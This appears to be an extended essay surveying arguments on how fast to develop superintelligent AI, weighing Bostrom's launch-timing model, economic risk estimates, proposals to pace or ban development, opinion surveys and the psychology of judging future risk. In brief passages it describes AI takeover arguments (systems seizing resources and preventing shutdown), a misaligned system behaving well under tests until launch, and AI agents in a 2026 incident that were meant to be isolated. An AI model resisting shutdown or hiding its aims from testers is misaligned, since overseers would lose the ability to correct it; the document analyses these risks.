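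This reasoning takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The *impersonal view* also counts future people who may never exist. Extinction would prevent all their lives, so the survival of humanity matters far more to the timing than deaths during the wait. Bostrom left this view for future work, but we can adapt the model to it by replacing m with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, assuming that a successful superintelligence would end that risk. If that risk were, for illustration, 0.1 percent a year, people should wait 39 years, until the risk from AI falls to about 1 percent.

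The table shows the best wait if the risk starts at 50 percent.

| Rate at which the risk falls (r) | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | No wait | 170 years |
| 5% a year | 8 years | 65 years |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 39 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 11 years |

On the person-affecting view, very slow and very fast safety research are both reasons to launch early. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. On the impersonal view, slow research is a reason to wait much longer. At the present rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during a 39-year delay, and an earlier launch might have saved many of them.

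Bostrom's 2.5 percent is probably too high for the near future. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are fairly young. Using 0.75 percent raises the best wait in the example from 9 years to almost 20. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait is probably between the two.

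### What makes the wait longer or shorter

Many people care less about benefits that are far in the future. Bostrom allows for this by discounting each future year by a fixed percentage. In the example, his full formula gives a wait of 9.5 years without discounting and 11.6 years with a discount of 3 percent a year, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value when discounted.

If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because people have more reason to launch sooner. But even if life would be a million times better, they should still wait about 3.4 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy any of it.

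People also tend to be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Allowing for this caution lengthens the wait somewhat, but Bostrom finds that it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

The best date also depends on a person's age. If the grandmother has a 10 percent chance of dying each year, the simplified rule favors launching at once, even if the launch carries a 50 percent risk. Her ten-year-old granddaughter will probably have only about a 0.2 percent chance of dying each year even at forty, so she should prefer to wait around 30 years. Each may care more about the other than about herself, but Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out across a population, since people love their parents as well as their children.

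He argues that giving priority to the worst-off favors speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. To counter the objection that 70 years or so is enough for anyone, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but not that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

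### Developing quickly and pausing before deployment

The simplified model assumes that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after the first full system exists, when researchers can test that system and get its help. He thinks this very rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a long slowdown. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely.

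Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and six months of work on it cuts that to 12 percent. Deaths during the pause are equivalent to only about one percentage point of risk, so the pause was well worth it. If the risk then falls by only 5 percent a year, waiting another year would reduce it by 0.6 of a percentage point, but deaths in that year would be equivalent to 2.2 points. On the person-affecting view, it is therefore time to launch. On the impersonal view, with the same 0.1 percent background risk as before, people should wait another 36 years.

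Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than fixing the date in advance. In one version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy there is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Such tests would identify a system with an 80 percent risk fairly quickly, but they would be little help in distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

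The advice depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system without releasing it, which may be harder than Bostrom's model allows. The 1,200 AI agents that took part in the July 2026 incident were supposed to be isolated. A misaligned system might also behave well until after launch, in which case passing tests would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

Conditions outside the laboratory could also change how long the pause should last. If nearly finished AI made biological weapons easier to build, waiting would become more dangerous. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow aging, fewer people would die during the wait. In Bostrom's example, a therapy cuts age-related decline by 90 percent, and fifty years of waiting would then carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years does now.

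### How much risk higher incomes would justify

Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. His answer depends on how much people still gain from extra money once they are well off.

Jones uses a number for risk aversion to describe how much extra income adds to well-being as people get richer. If it is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount, however rich people already are. If it is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times that person's annual consumption, or roughly $250,000. With risk aversion of 2, this puts present well-being at 6 on a scale where infinite wealth would reach only 7.

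On that scale, an immediate jump to infinite wealth would justify at most a 14 percent chance of extinction if incomes would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would gradually make people richer anyway, which halves the limit to 7 percent. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth accepting in several cases.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
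|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Jones finds the results in the first row unappealing, and economists usually assume risk aversion above 1. At those levels, even spectacular growth justifies only a small risk, while doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of more than one in four. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

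In a second model, the risk builds up over time. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, people with risk aversion of 1 should use AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, nobody in the model should use AI. Poorer people gain more from each dollar, so they could reasonably accept a risk that a richer person would refuse.

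One of Jones's results complicates the impersonal view. Giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious if AI only raises incomes. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people must use AI now or never. If research could make AI safer before people use it, later generations would still get their longer lives and would be more likely to exist. Jones acknowledges leaving out both safety research and delay.

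### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, consider the risk so high that none of these calculations would favor a launch. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their aims, so nobody can be sure what a system will end up pursuing.
2. A system with almost any aim would have reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
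3. A superintelligent system could succeed at both, and people would have no way to correct the mistake.

They want a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing facilities it needs and on research into better algorithms. But according to Bostrom, they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely.

If supporters of a ban are right about the risk, Bostrom's simplest rule supports them. With a 99 percent chance of extinction, people have a 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years, or 14 years on average, which is less than the 40 they can expect now. So even someone who counts only people alive today could support a ban, and the dispute is mostly about how likely extinction is.

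Amodei rejects the argument as too theoretical. In an early 2026 essay, he wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for optimism, he should set them out in detail. That seems fair. Experience with today's systems is a good reason to doubt a 99 percent forecast, but weaker evidence about systems far more capable than their makers.

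### Whether only living people should count

Häggström objects even more strongly to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom became famous partly for arguing that the vast number of possible future people makes preventing extinction a moral priority, but this paper leaves them out. Häggström also complains that the paper measures how long and how well people live and largely ignores what they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

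His other complaint is about consent. He proposes requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and its comparison with surgery makes this omission harder to defend, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

Several commenters online similarly argued that people alive today care about their descendants and the future of humanity, so a calculation that serves those people can't leave the future out. Bostrom replied that philosophers often study one moral view at a time, and that he doesn't endorse the one in the paper as the whole truth. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. But this spending doesn't show that citizens would be indifferent to extinction.

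One commenter pointed out that the simplest model doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a plan to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan horrifying. The chance of extinction is arguably worse, since the plan leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong for reasons the model omits. Jones similarly concedes that many people would consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

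Others noted that some outcomes are worse than death. A ruler with superintelligent AI might keep people alive in misery. If the bad outcome were 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good, the limit in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

His conclusions also change if people care even a little about the future. Another commenter asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy to benefit later generations. In the simplified example, this lengthens the wait from 9 years to about 19 and lowers the risk at launch from 20 percent to about 7 percent. Someone who cares mainly about living people could therefore favor a much longer delay than the person-affecting calculation implies.

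### Institutions that can't speed up

All of these models count deaths and incomes but leave out the politics of a rapid transition. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up decisions, because people would still need time to think and negotiate, and legislatures would keep to their usual schedules.

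If a century of events were compressed into a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Procedures can cause delays even in an emergency. In 2020, American officials held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

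Suppose a government needs three years to pass an income-protection law and start making payments. If AI takes over 2 percent of jobs a year, 6 percent are gone when payments start, compared with 45 percent if it takes over 15 percent a year. In the faster case, a displaced claims processor may have lost her home before the first payment arrives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't conclude that fast progress is worse overall. AI could advise officials, and some problems can wait until better AI can help. But other problems would arrive before that AI does, and some solutions need agreement in advance. For example, companies and countries may find it easier to promise to share power before they know which of them will have it.

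Extra time also helps only if governments use it. Britain's industrial revolution was slow by these standards, and wages still lagged behind output for 60 years. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), argue that governments could reduce the risks without slowing AI much. Under their proposal, governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

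### Whether a delay would reduce the risk

Slowing AI down helps only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to make later models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of building each stronger model from the danger of having a model in use. If a company builds the same models more slowly, the danger of building them stays the same, and each model has more time to do harm.

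Gan works through a scenario in which regulators limit the risk of catastrophe to about 1 percent a month and allow at most a year's delay, because a rival could catch up in about that time. Without further safety work, the final model's risk would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if the company used all its computing power for this work, it would take more than 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the company couldn't meet both the limit and the deadline.

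A company could use the time by working only on safety at first and then catching up. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can develop its models at the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and keep the rest working on safety. Gan finds that such a policy could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and that customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

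The strongest argument against delay is that someone less careful might launch first. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 10 percent risk of disaster, or wait a year and cut that to 5 percent, while a careless rival's launch would carry a 40 percent risk. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of launching first during that year, the overall risk of waiting is 12 percent, which is higher than the risk of launching now. Waiting is safer only if the rival's chance of launching first is below about 14 percent.

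Bostrom therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. It needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are currently only a few months. A government ban could last longer, though an exemption for national security might move the work into the military. An international ban could cover that work too, but it would need inspections strict enough to catch cheaters, and it might become permanent or give its enforcers dangerous power. He also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress more sudden when the pause ended.

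In 2026, support for slowing down grew inside the AI industry. In July, according to IFP, a US policy organization, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed tentative rules for American companies. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Only months earlier, Häggström had accused him of wanting to go full speed ahead.

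Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good criticism of any model that treats the risk as fixed. It also means that a year of delay could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how people use it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he questions whether the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the company currently winning. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly says that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace. Those processes can't easily speed up, so voters may get a say only if companies or governments slow AI down before consulting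 them.

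## How people react to these futures

Most Americans would probably ask for slower AI progress if they got a say. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Forty percent expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16 percent expected it to be positive, and 31 percent expected it to be equally positive and negative.

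Worry has also grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults on how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally both. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned and 18 percent were more excited. Most people (71 percent) now expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years.

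The change is largest among adults under 30. Over five years, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 31 to 55 percent. Most of them use chatbots, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain their concern. People can find a tool useful and still dread what it will lead to. In the February survey, 30 percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

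None of these questions described abundant AI. Someone who answers "concerned" may be thinking of mass unemployment, fake videos or the people who run AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The polls are good evidence that Americans dislike the way AI is going, but weaker evidence about whether they would want the hypothetical family's life.

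### Experts and the public

Experts are more hopeful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May survey of AI experts, the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. The table shows some of their expectations for the next 20 years.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
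|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on the United States will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters were the most positive about AI's overall impact, and most of them don't work on AI, so the optimism probably isn't just a matter of people thinking well of their own field. Superforecasters may still be better placed than most people to cope with the change. The experts weren't positive about everything, and were about as worried about relationships as the public was.

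The 42 percent of the public who expect a positive impact are hard to reconcile with the 16 percent in the February survey, since both surveys asked about the next 20 years. But Gottfried and colleagues let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and the institute's respondents belong to a forecasting panel, so they may be unusually interested in the subject. The two samples of the public differ more from each other than the public and the experts do in the institute's own survey.

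Averages and labels such as "optimist" also hide that many individual experts take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

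### How wording and order change the answers

Small differences between questions can make the same public look hostile or undecided. Gallup asked about AI's effect on society and let people answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives and offered no middle answer. The last two rows come from Gottfried and colleagues.

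| Subject of the question | More harm, or negative | Equal | More good, or positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society (Gallup's question) | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Day-to-day life (Quinnipiac's question) | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Society over the next 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| The respondent over the next 20 years | 31% | 27% | 23% |

A journalist could use the Quinnipiac figure to report that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, or the Gallup figure to report that most don't. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 16 percent would have moved to "more harm" when the middle answer disappeared, and at least 25 percent to "more good". That would suggest that people in the middle lean hopeful. But the two questions also differ in subject. The last two rows show that people are less gloomy about their own future than about society's, which probably explains some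 of the movement toward "more good".

Some people pick the first answer that seems acceptable, so an answer gains support by coming first. Pew Research Center (2026) therefore lists "more excited" first for some respondents and "more concerned" first for others. "Equally concerned and excited" always comes last, so swapping the other two can't remove any effect of that position.

Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so the answers should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of machines reaching this point for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116, almost 70 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The researchers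 asked about occupations had first considered specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made automation seem further away.

Researchers' forecasts also differed depending on how the question was asked, even when the future described was the same. Some estimated the probability that machines would be able to do every task within a fixed number of years, and others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a fixed level. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away.

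A survey question can also measure something other than what its authors report. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panelists would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as the chance of each. But a forecaster who is sure progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 25 percent for rapid progress while believing its chance is zero. After commenters pointed out the problem, the institute revised its report and the post presenting it, *Introducing LEAP*.

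Because of these effects, a change over time in answers to the same question is usually better evidence than any single figure, though the trend can depend on the starting year. In Gallup's survey, the share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, but it had been 40 percent in 2023.

### Dislike and disbelief

People who hear about the family that lives on a government payment might say "I'd hate that" or "that will never happen". The first response is about how good that future would be, and the second is about how likely it is. These are separate judgments, so a person can dread a future and still think it almost certain.

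Many survey questions mix what people expect from AI with how they feel about it. Someone might say that AI doesn't concern them because they expect huge changes and welcome them, or because they expect AI to change little. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a question that comes closer to measuring expectations alone. Respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, in which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average was 8.06 for experts and 7.25 for the public. The public expects less change than the experts do and likes the prospect less, so its greater pessimism can't come from expecting a bigger transformation.

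It can be hard to tell whether someone dislikes a future or doesn't believe in it. Suppose the claims processor says she would hate to live on the payment. She may mean that she would miss her work, or she may think the government would cut the payment within a few years. We could ask her to suppose that nobody could ever cut it. If the idea now appeals to her, her objection was mostly disbelief, and a good enough legal guarantee might answer it, but no guarantee will help if she still hates the idea.

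Evidence of AI's abilities is a reason to doubt them less, but not a reason to like a world without jobs. For example, in 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later.

### Accepting an argument without feeling it

People can accept that a risk is serious and still not feel that it is real. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described his own experience of this in a 2023 essay on the risk that misaligned AI could destroy humanity. When he first heard about that risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments, found them strong and began to work on the subject, but the risk still didn't feel real to him. He could picture nuclear war as burned cities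 and a pandemic as hazmat suits. When he asked a colleague how to picture AI killing everyone, the colleague suggested "whirling knives".

At first he took his calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He trusted it less after things he already expected still surprised him at a gut level. For example, he agreed with a friend who said that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations. Months later he read a paper in which researchers had put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself, although he had expected almost everything in the paper.

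He argues that this pattern leads to inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone sees an 80 percent chance that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But the model is still abstract to them, so today they may guess that they would be only 20 percent worried if it turned out to be frightening. Their estimate is then 18 percent, and it will probably jump when the model arrives, even though they expected all along that the model would be frightening.

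People can reasonably think they will probably become more worried, as long as they don't expect their estimate to rise on average. The person who starts at 42 percent has an 80 percent chance of ending up at 50 and a 20 percent chance of dropping to 10, which averages to 42. So nobody should see more than a 10 percent chance that their estimate will one day be ten times as high. If someone at 1 percent today saw a 20 percent chance of reaching 10 percent, their average future estimate would be at least 2 percent, so they should be at least at 2 percent already. Likewise, someone who is 99.99 percent sure of disaster should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent.

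Carlsmith applied this to an earlier report, in which he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65 percent. Together, these estimates imply that he would be about 92 percent confident of avoiding catastrophe if such AI existed. He realized that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced such AI, and decided that 5 percent was too low.

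This correction assumes that he would judge better up close, which he admits isn't always true. For example, people who fear flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today just because they know they'll panic on the plane. He also noticed that his gut reaction is sometimes weaker than expected, because a machine that once sounded like science fiction arrives on an ordinary day when his back still hurts.

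Getting one's gut feelings to match one's beliefs can be harmful. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student replying to the essay describes what happened when he accepted on a gut level that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and postponed his exams. He also cared less about helping others and more about protecting himself. The experience did lead him to examine his beliefs about AI more closely, and he thought they had improved somewhat, but not enough to make up for the harm.

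The student warns that his case may not be typical, because he has a history of obsessive rumination and had other difficulties at the time. He was also already good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had less to gain than most people. Carlsmith replied that the practical question of how to handle such feelings is separate from what to believe. The student's experience suggests that the two questions are hard to separate, since he found he was thinking less clearly in general.

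People can also believe that a good future is likely without feeling anything about it. Someone might agree that AI will probably produce a treatment for Alzheimer's and feel nothing until a relative starts taking it.

### Why descriptions of utopia repel people

Even when people can picture a good future, they often dislike it. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the British weekly *Tribune* (1943), thought that writers could describe happiness convincingly only as relief from something worse. In *A Christmas Carol*, the Cratchits enjoy their dinner because they are usually short of food and Christmas comes once a year. H. G. Wells imagined worlds without war, poverty, disease or overwork. Orwell granted that everyone wants to abolish those things, but doubted that anyone wants to live in the worlds Wells described.

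Orwell found the same failure in writers he admired. Jonathan Swift's attack on human society in *Gulliver's Travels* is devastating, but the wise horses he offers as an ideal are dreary. Preachers can terrify people with Hell but have little to say about Heaven beyond gold and hymns. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who "thinks happiness consists in not having toothache", because they try to make the brief pleasure of relief last forever.

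Orwell, a socialist, still thought people should try to improve the world. Soldiers were bleeding to death in the Russian snow as he wrote, and he thought making such deaths impossible was a good goal. But he thought it was a mistake to describe in detail what would come afterward. His view is a problem for anyone who, like Cave, wants people to have hopeful visions to aim for.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky adds two complaints to Orwell's. Besides sounding dull because they lack conflict, utopias sound homogeneous because a writer can't easily describe millions of people living in different ways. They also sound alien because they lack things that people value without noticing. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. He thinks each feature sounds like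 an improvement, but when he pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

The novel's summary mentions no fake smiles. Karnofsky seems to doubt that people in such a place would really be content, and to dislike the place he imagines instead. So his dislike of the utopia depends partly on disbelief, as the claims processor's might.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky also reports asking several hundred people online to rate some utopias. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale, but single features did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all averaged 4.5 or higher.

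This difference could arise even if people know what they want, because a full description gives them more to object to. If a utopia has ten features and a reader has a 90 percent chance of liking each, independently of the others, the reader has only a 35 percent chance of liking all ten. The survey was small and informal, so the exact scores matter less than the gap between the scores for the parts and the whole.

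### Comparing the explanations

The scores are evidence against the simplest version of Orwell's explanation, that people need conflict as such. If they did, they should have been less enthusiastic about a world without violence. They may want milder kinds of struggle, such as rivalry or the risk of failing at something they care about. In one of Karnofsky's imagined worlds, nobody needs to work for food or medicine, but people still compete to make popular art and games, and many are disappointed. Orwell's evidence also comes mostly from literature, and a quiet life can be pleasant even if it is boring to read about and hard to make into a story.

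Homogeneity has somewhat better support. In the highest-scoring utopia, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others. One centered on government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left. But in the top-scoring utopia, everyone could also afford whatever they wanted and felt fulfilled. Its description included little about daily life, so readers could fill in the details to suit themselves. Karnofsky admits that this vagueness makes the world hard to picture and therefore not very compelling.

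People may give some benefits little weight because harms are easier to picture. The claims processor's empty desk is easy to imagine, while a woman who never gets Alzheimer's because of a new drug looks like any other healthy woman. But this explanation works best for harms that people have already seen. Carlsmith could easily picture a bombed city but had great trouble picturing an AI catastrophe, so the unfamiliar danger felt smaller to him.

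Karnofsky's mildest utopia is today's world without cancer. Hardly anyone would object to that, and he expects objections to grow as more of ordinary life disappears, which fits a fear of losing what is familiar. But if that fear were the main cause of hostility to AI, older people should be the most hostile. In the February survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Younger people have more of their working lives ahead of them, which may matter more than attachment to the familiar.

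Karnofsky's favorite of his own utopias addresses several of these objections. People start in a waiting room with doors to very different worlds, choose one, and can arrange to come back and choose again. He finds this more satisfying than any of the worlds behind the doors, which suggests that the thought of being unable to leave is part of what repels people.

He also thinks it is reasonable to resist a radically different world that one hasn't reached step by step. Much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years might accept the changes gradually and reject any that went badly. A rapid transition would leave people much less time to do this.

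## When a gut reaction counts as evidence

A gut reaction like the claims processor's dislike of the payment can be a prediction, a value judgment or both. Intuition can help with each, but for different reasons. We can check predictions against what happens to learn whose hunches tend to be right. Value judgments are harder to check, because people could live through the transition and still disagree about whether it was good.

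### Hunches about what will happen

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to work out when a professional's hunches deserve trust. They expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition worked remarkably well. But they ended up agreeing on two conditions:

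1. The environment must be regular enough to give early signs of what is coming.
2. The person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely found that they were picking up real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

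Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible. They argue that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century, because so much of it depended on whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao were conceived as boys or girls.

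A rapid transition to abundant AI seems to fail both conditions. It has never happened, so nobody has practiced predicting it, and its politics could depend on similar accidents. This is a problem for pessimists who feel sure of disaster, for optimists who feel that things will work out because they usually have, and for people who feel calm, a feeling Carlsmith learned to distrust in himself.

A stronger gut feeling isn't more reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

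People can also be skilled at one part of their job and not another. An engineer who trains AI models soon learns whether a hunch about a training run was right, but gets no such feedback on a hunch about wages in 2040. Both the engineer and any listeners may fail to notice the move from one subject to the other. Superforecasters have more relevant practice, though mostly on questions that are resolved within about a year.

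Feedback can mislead when acting on an intuition helps make it come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. Similarly, an AI executive who feels certain that rivals will race, and therefore races, may prompt them to do so.

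Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise is real but develops only under particular conditions. So it helps to break a large prediction into parts and ask who has practice with each. The claims processor knows from long experience which mistakes her employer will tolerate to save money. Her hunch that the company will use AI before it works properly deserves some weight, but her hunch about what the government will do in 15 years deserves much less.

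### When one feeling answers two questions

People who like a technology tend to think it is both useful and safe, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether changing one of these beliefs would change the other. In the study, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read about either the risks or the benefits, and then rated both again.

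A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although it didn't mention any benefits. Likewise, people told that a technology had large benefits tended to see it as less risky. The proposed explanation is the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall feeling about something instead of judging its risks and benefits separately.

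Even when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. News of large benefits lowered perceived risk by about 0.6 points, and news of large risks lowered perceived benefits by about 1 point. But news that a technology had few benefits didn't make it seem riskier. They caution that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. For example, some people may just take "risky" to mean "bad".

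With AI, this shortcut could be badly misleading, because the benefits and the risks come largely from the same abilities. AI that can run a drug company's research with hardly any staff could probably also run a ministry with hardly any officials. So someone who feels less worried about a coup after reading about cures for cancer has learned nothing reassuring about coups, and may even have reason to worry more. Someone who starts to doubt the cures after reading about AI surveillance is making the opposite mistake.

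### Detailed stories

Most people imagine the future through stories, and details make a story more convincing. But each added detail also makes the story less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave the name *conjunction fallacy* to the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

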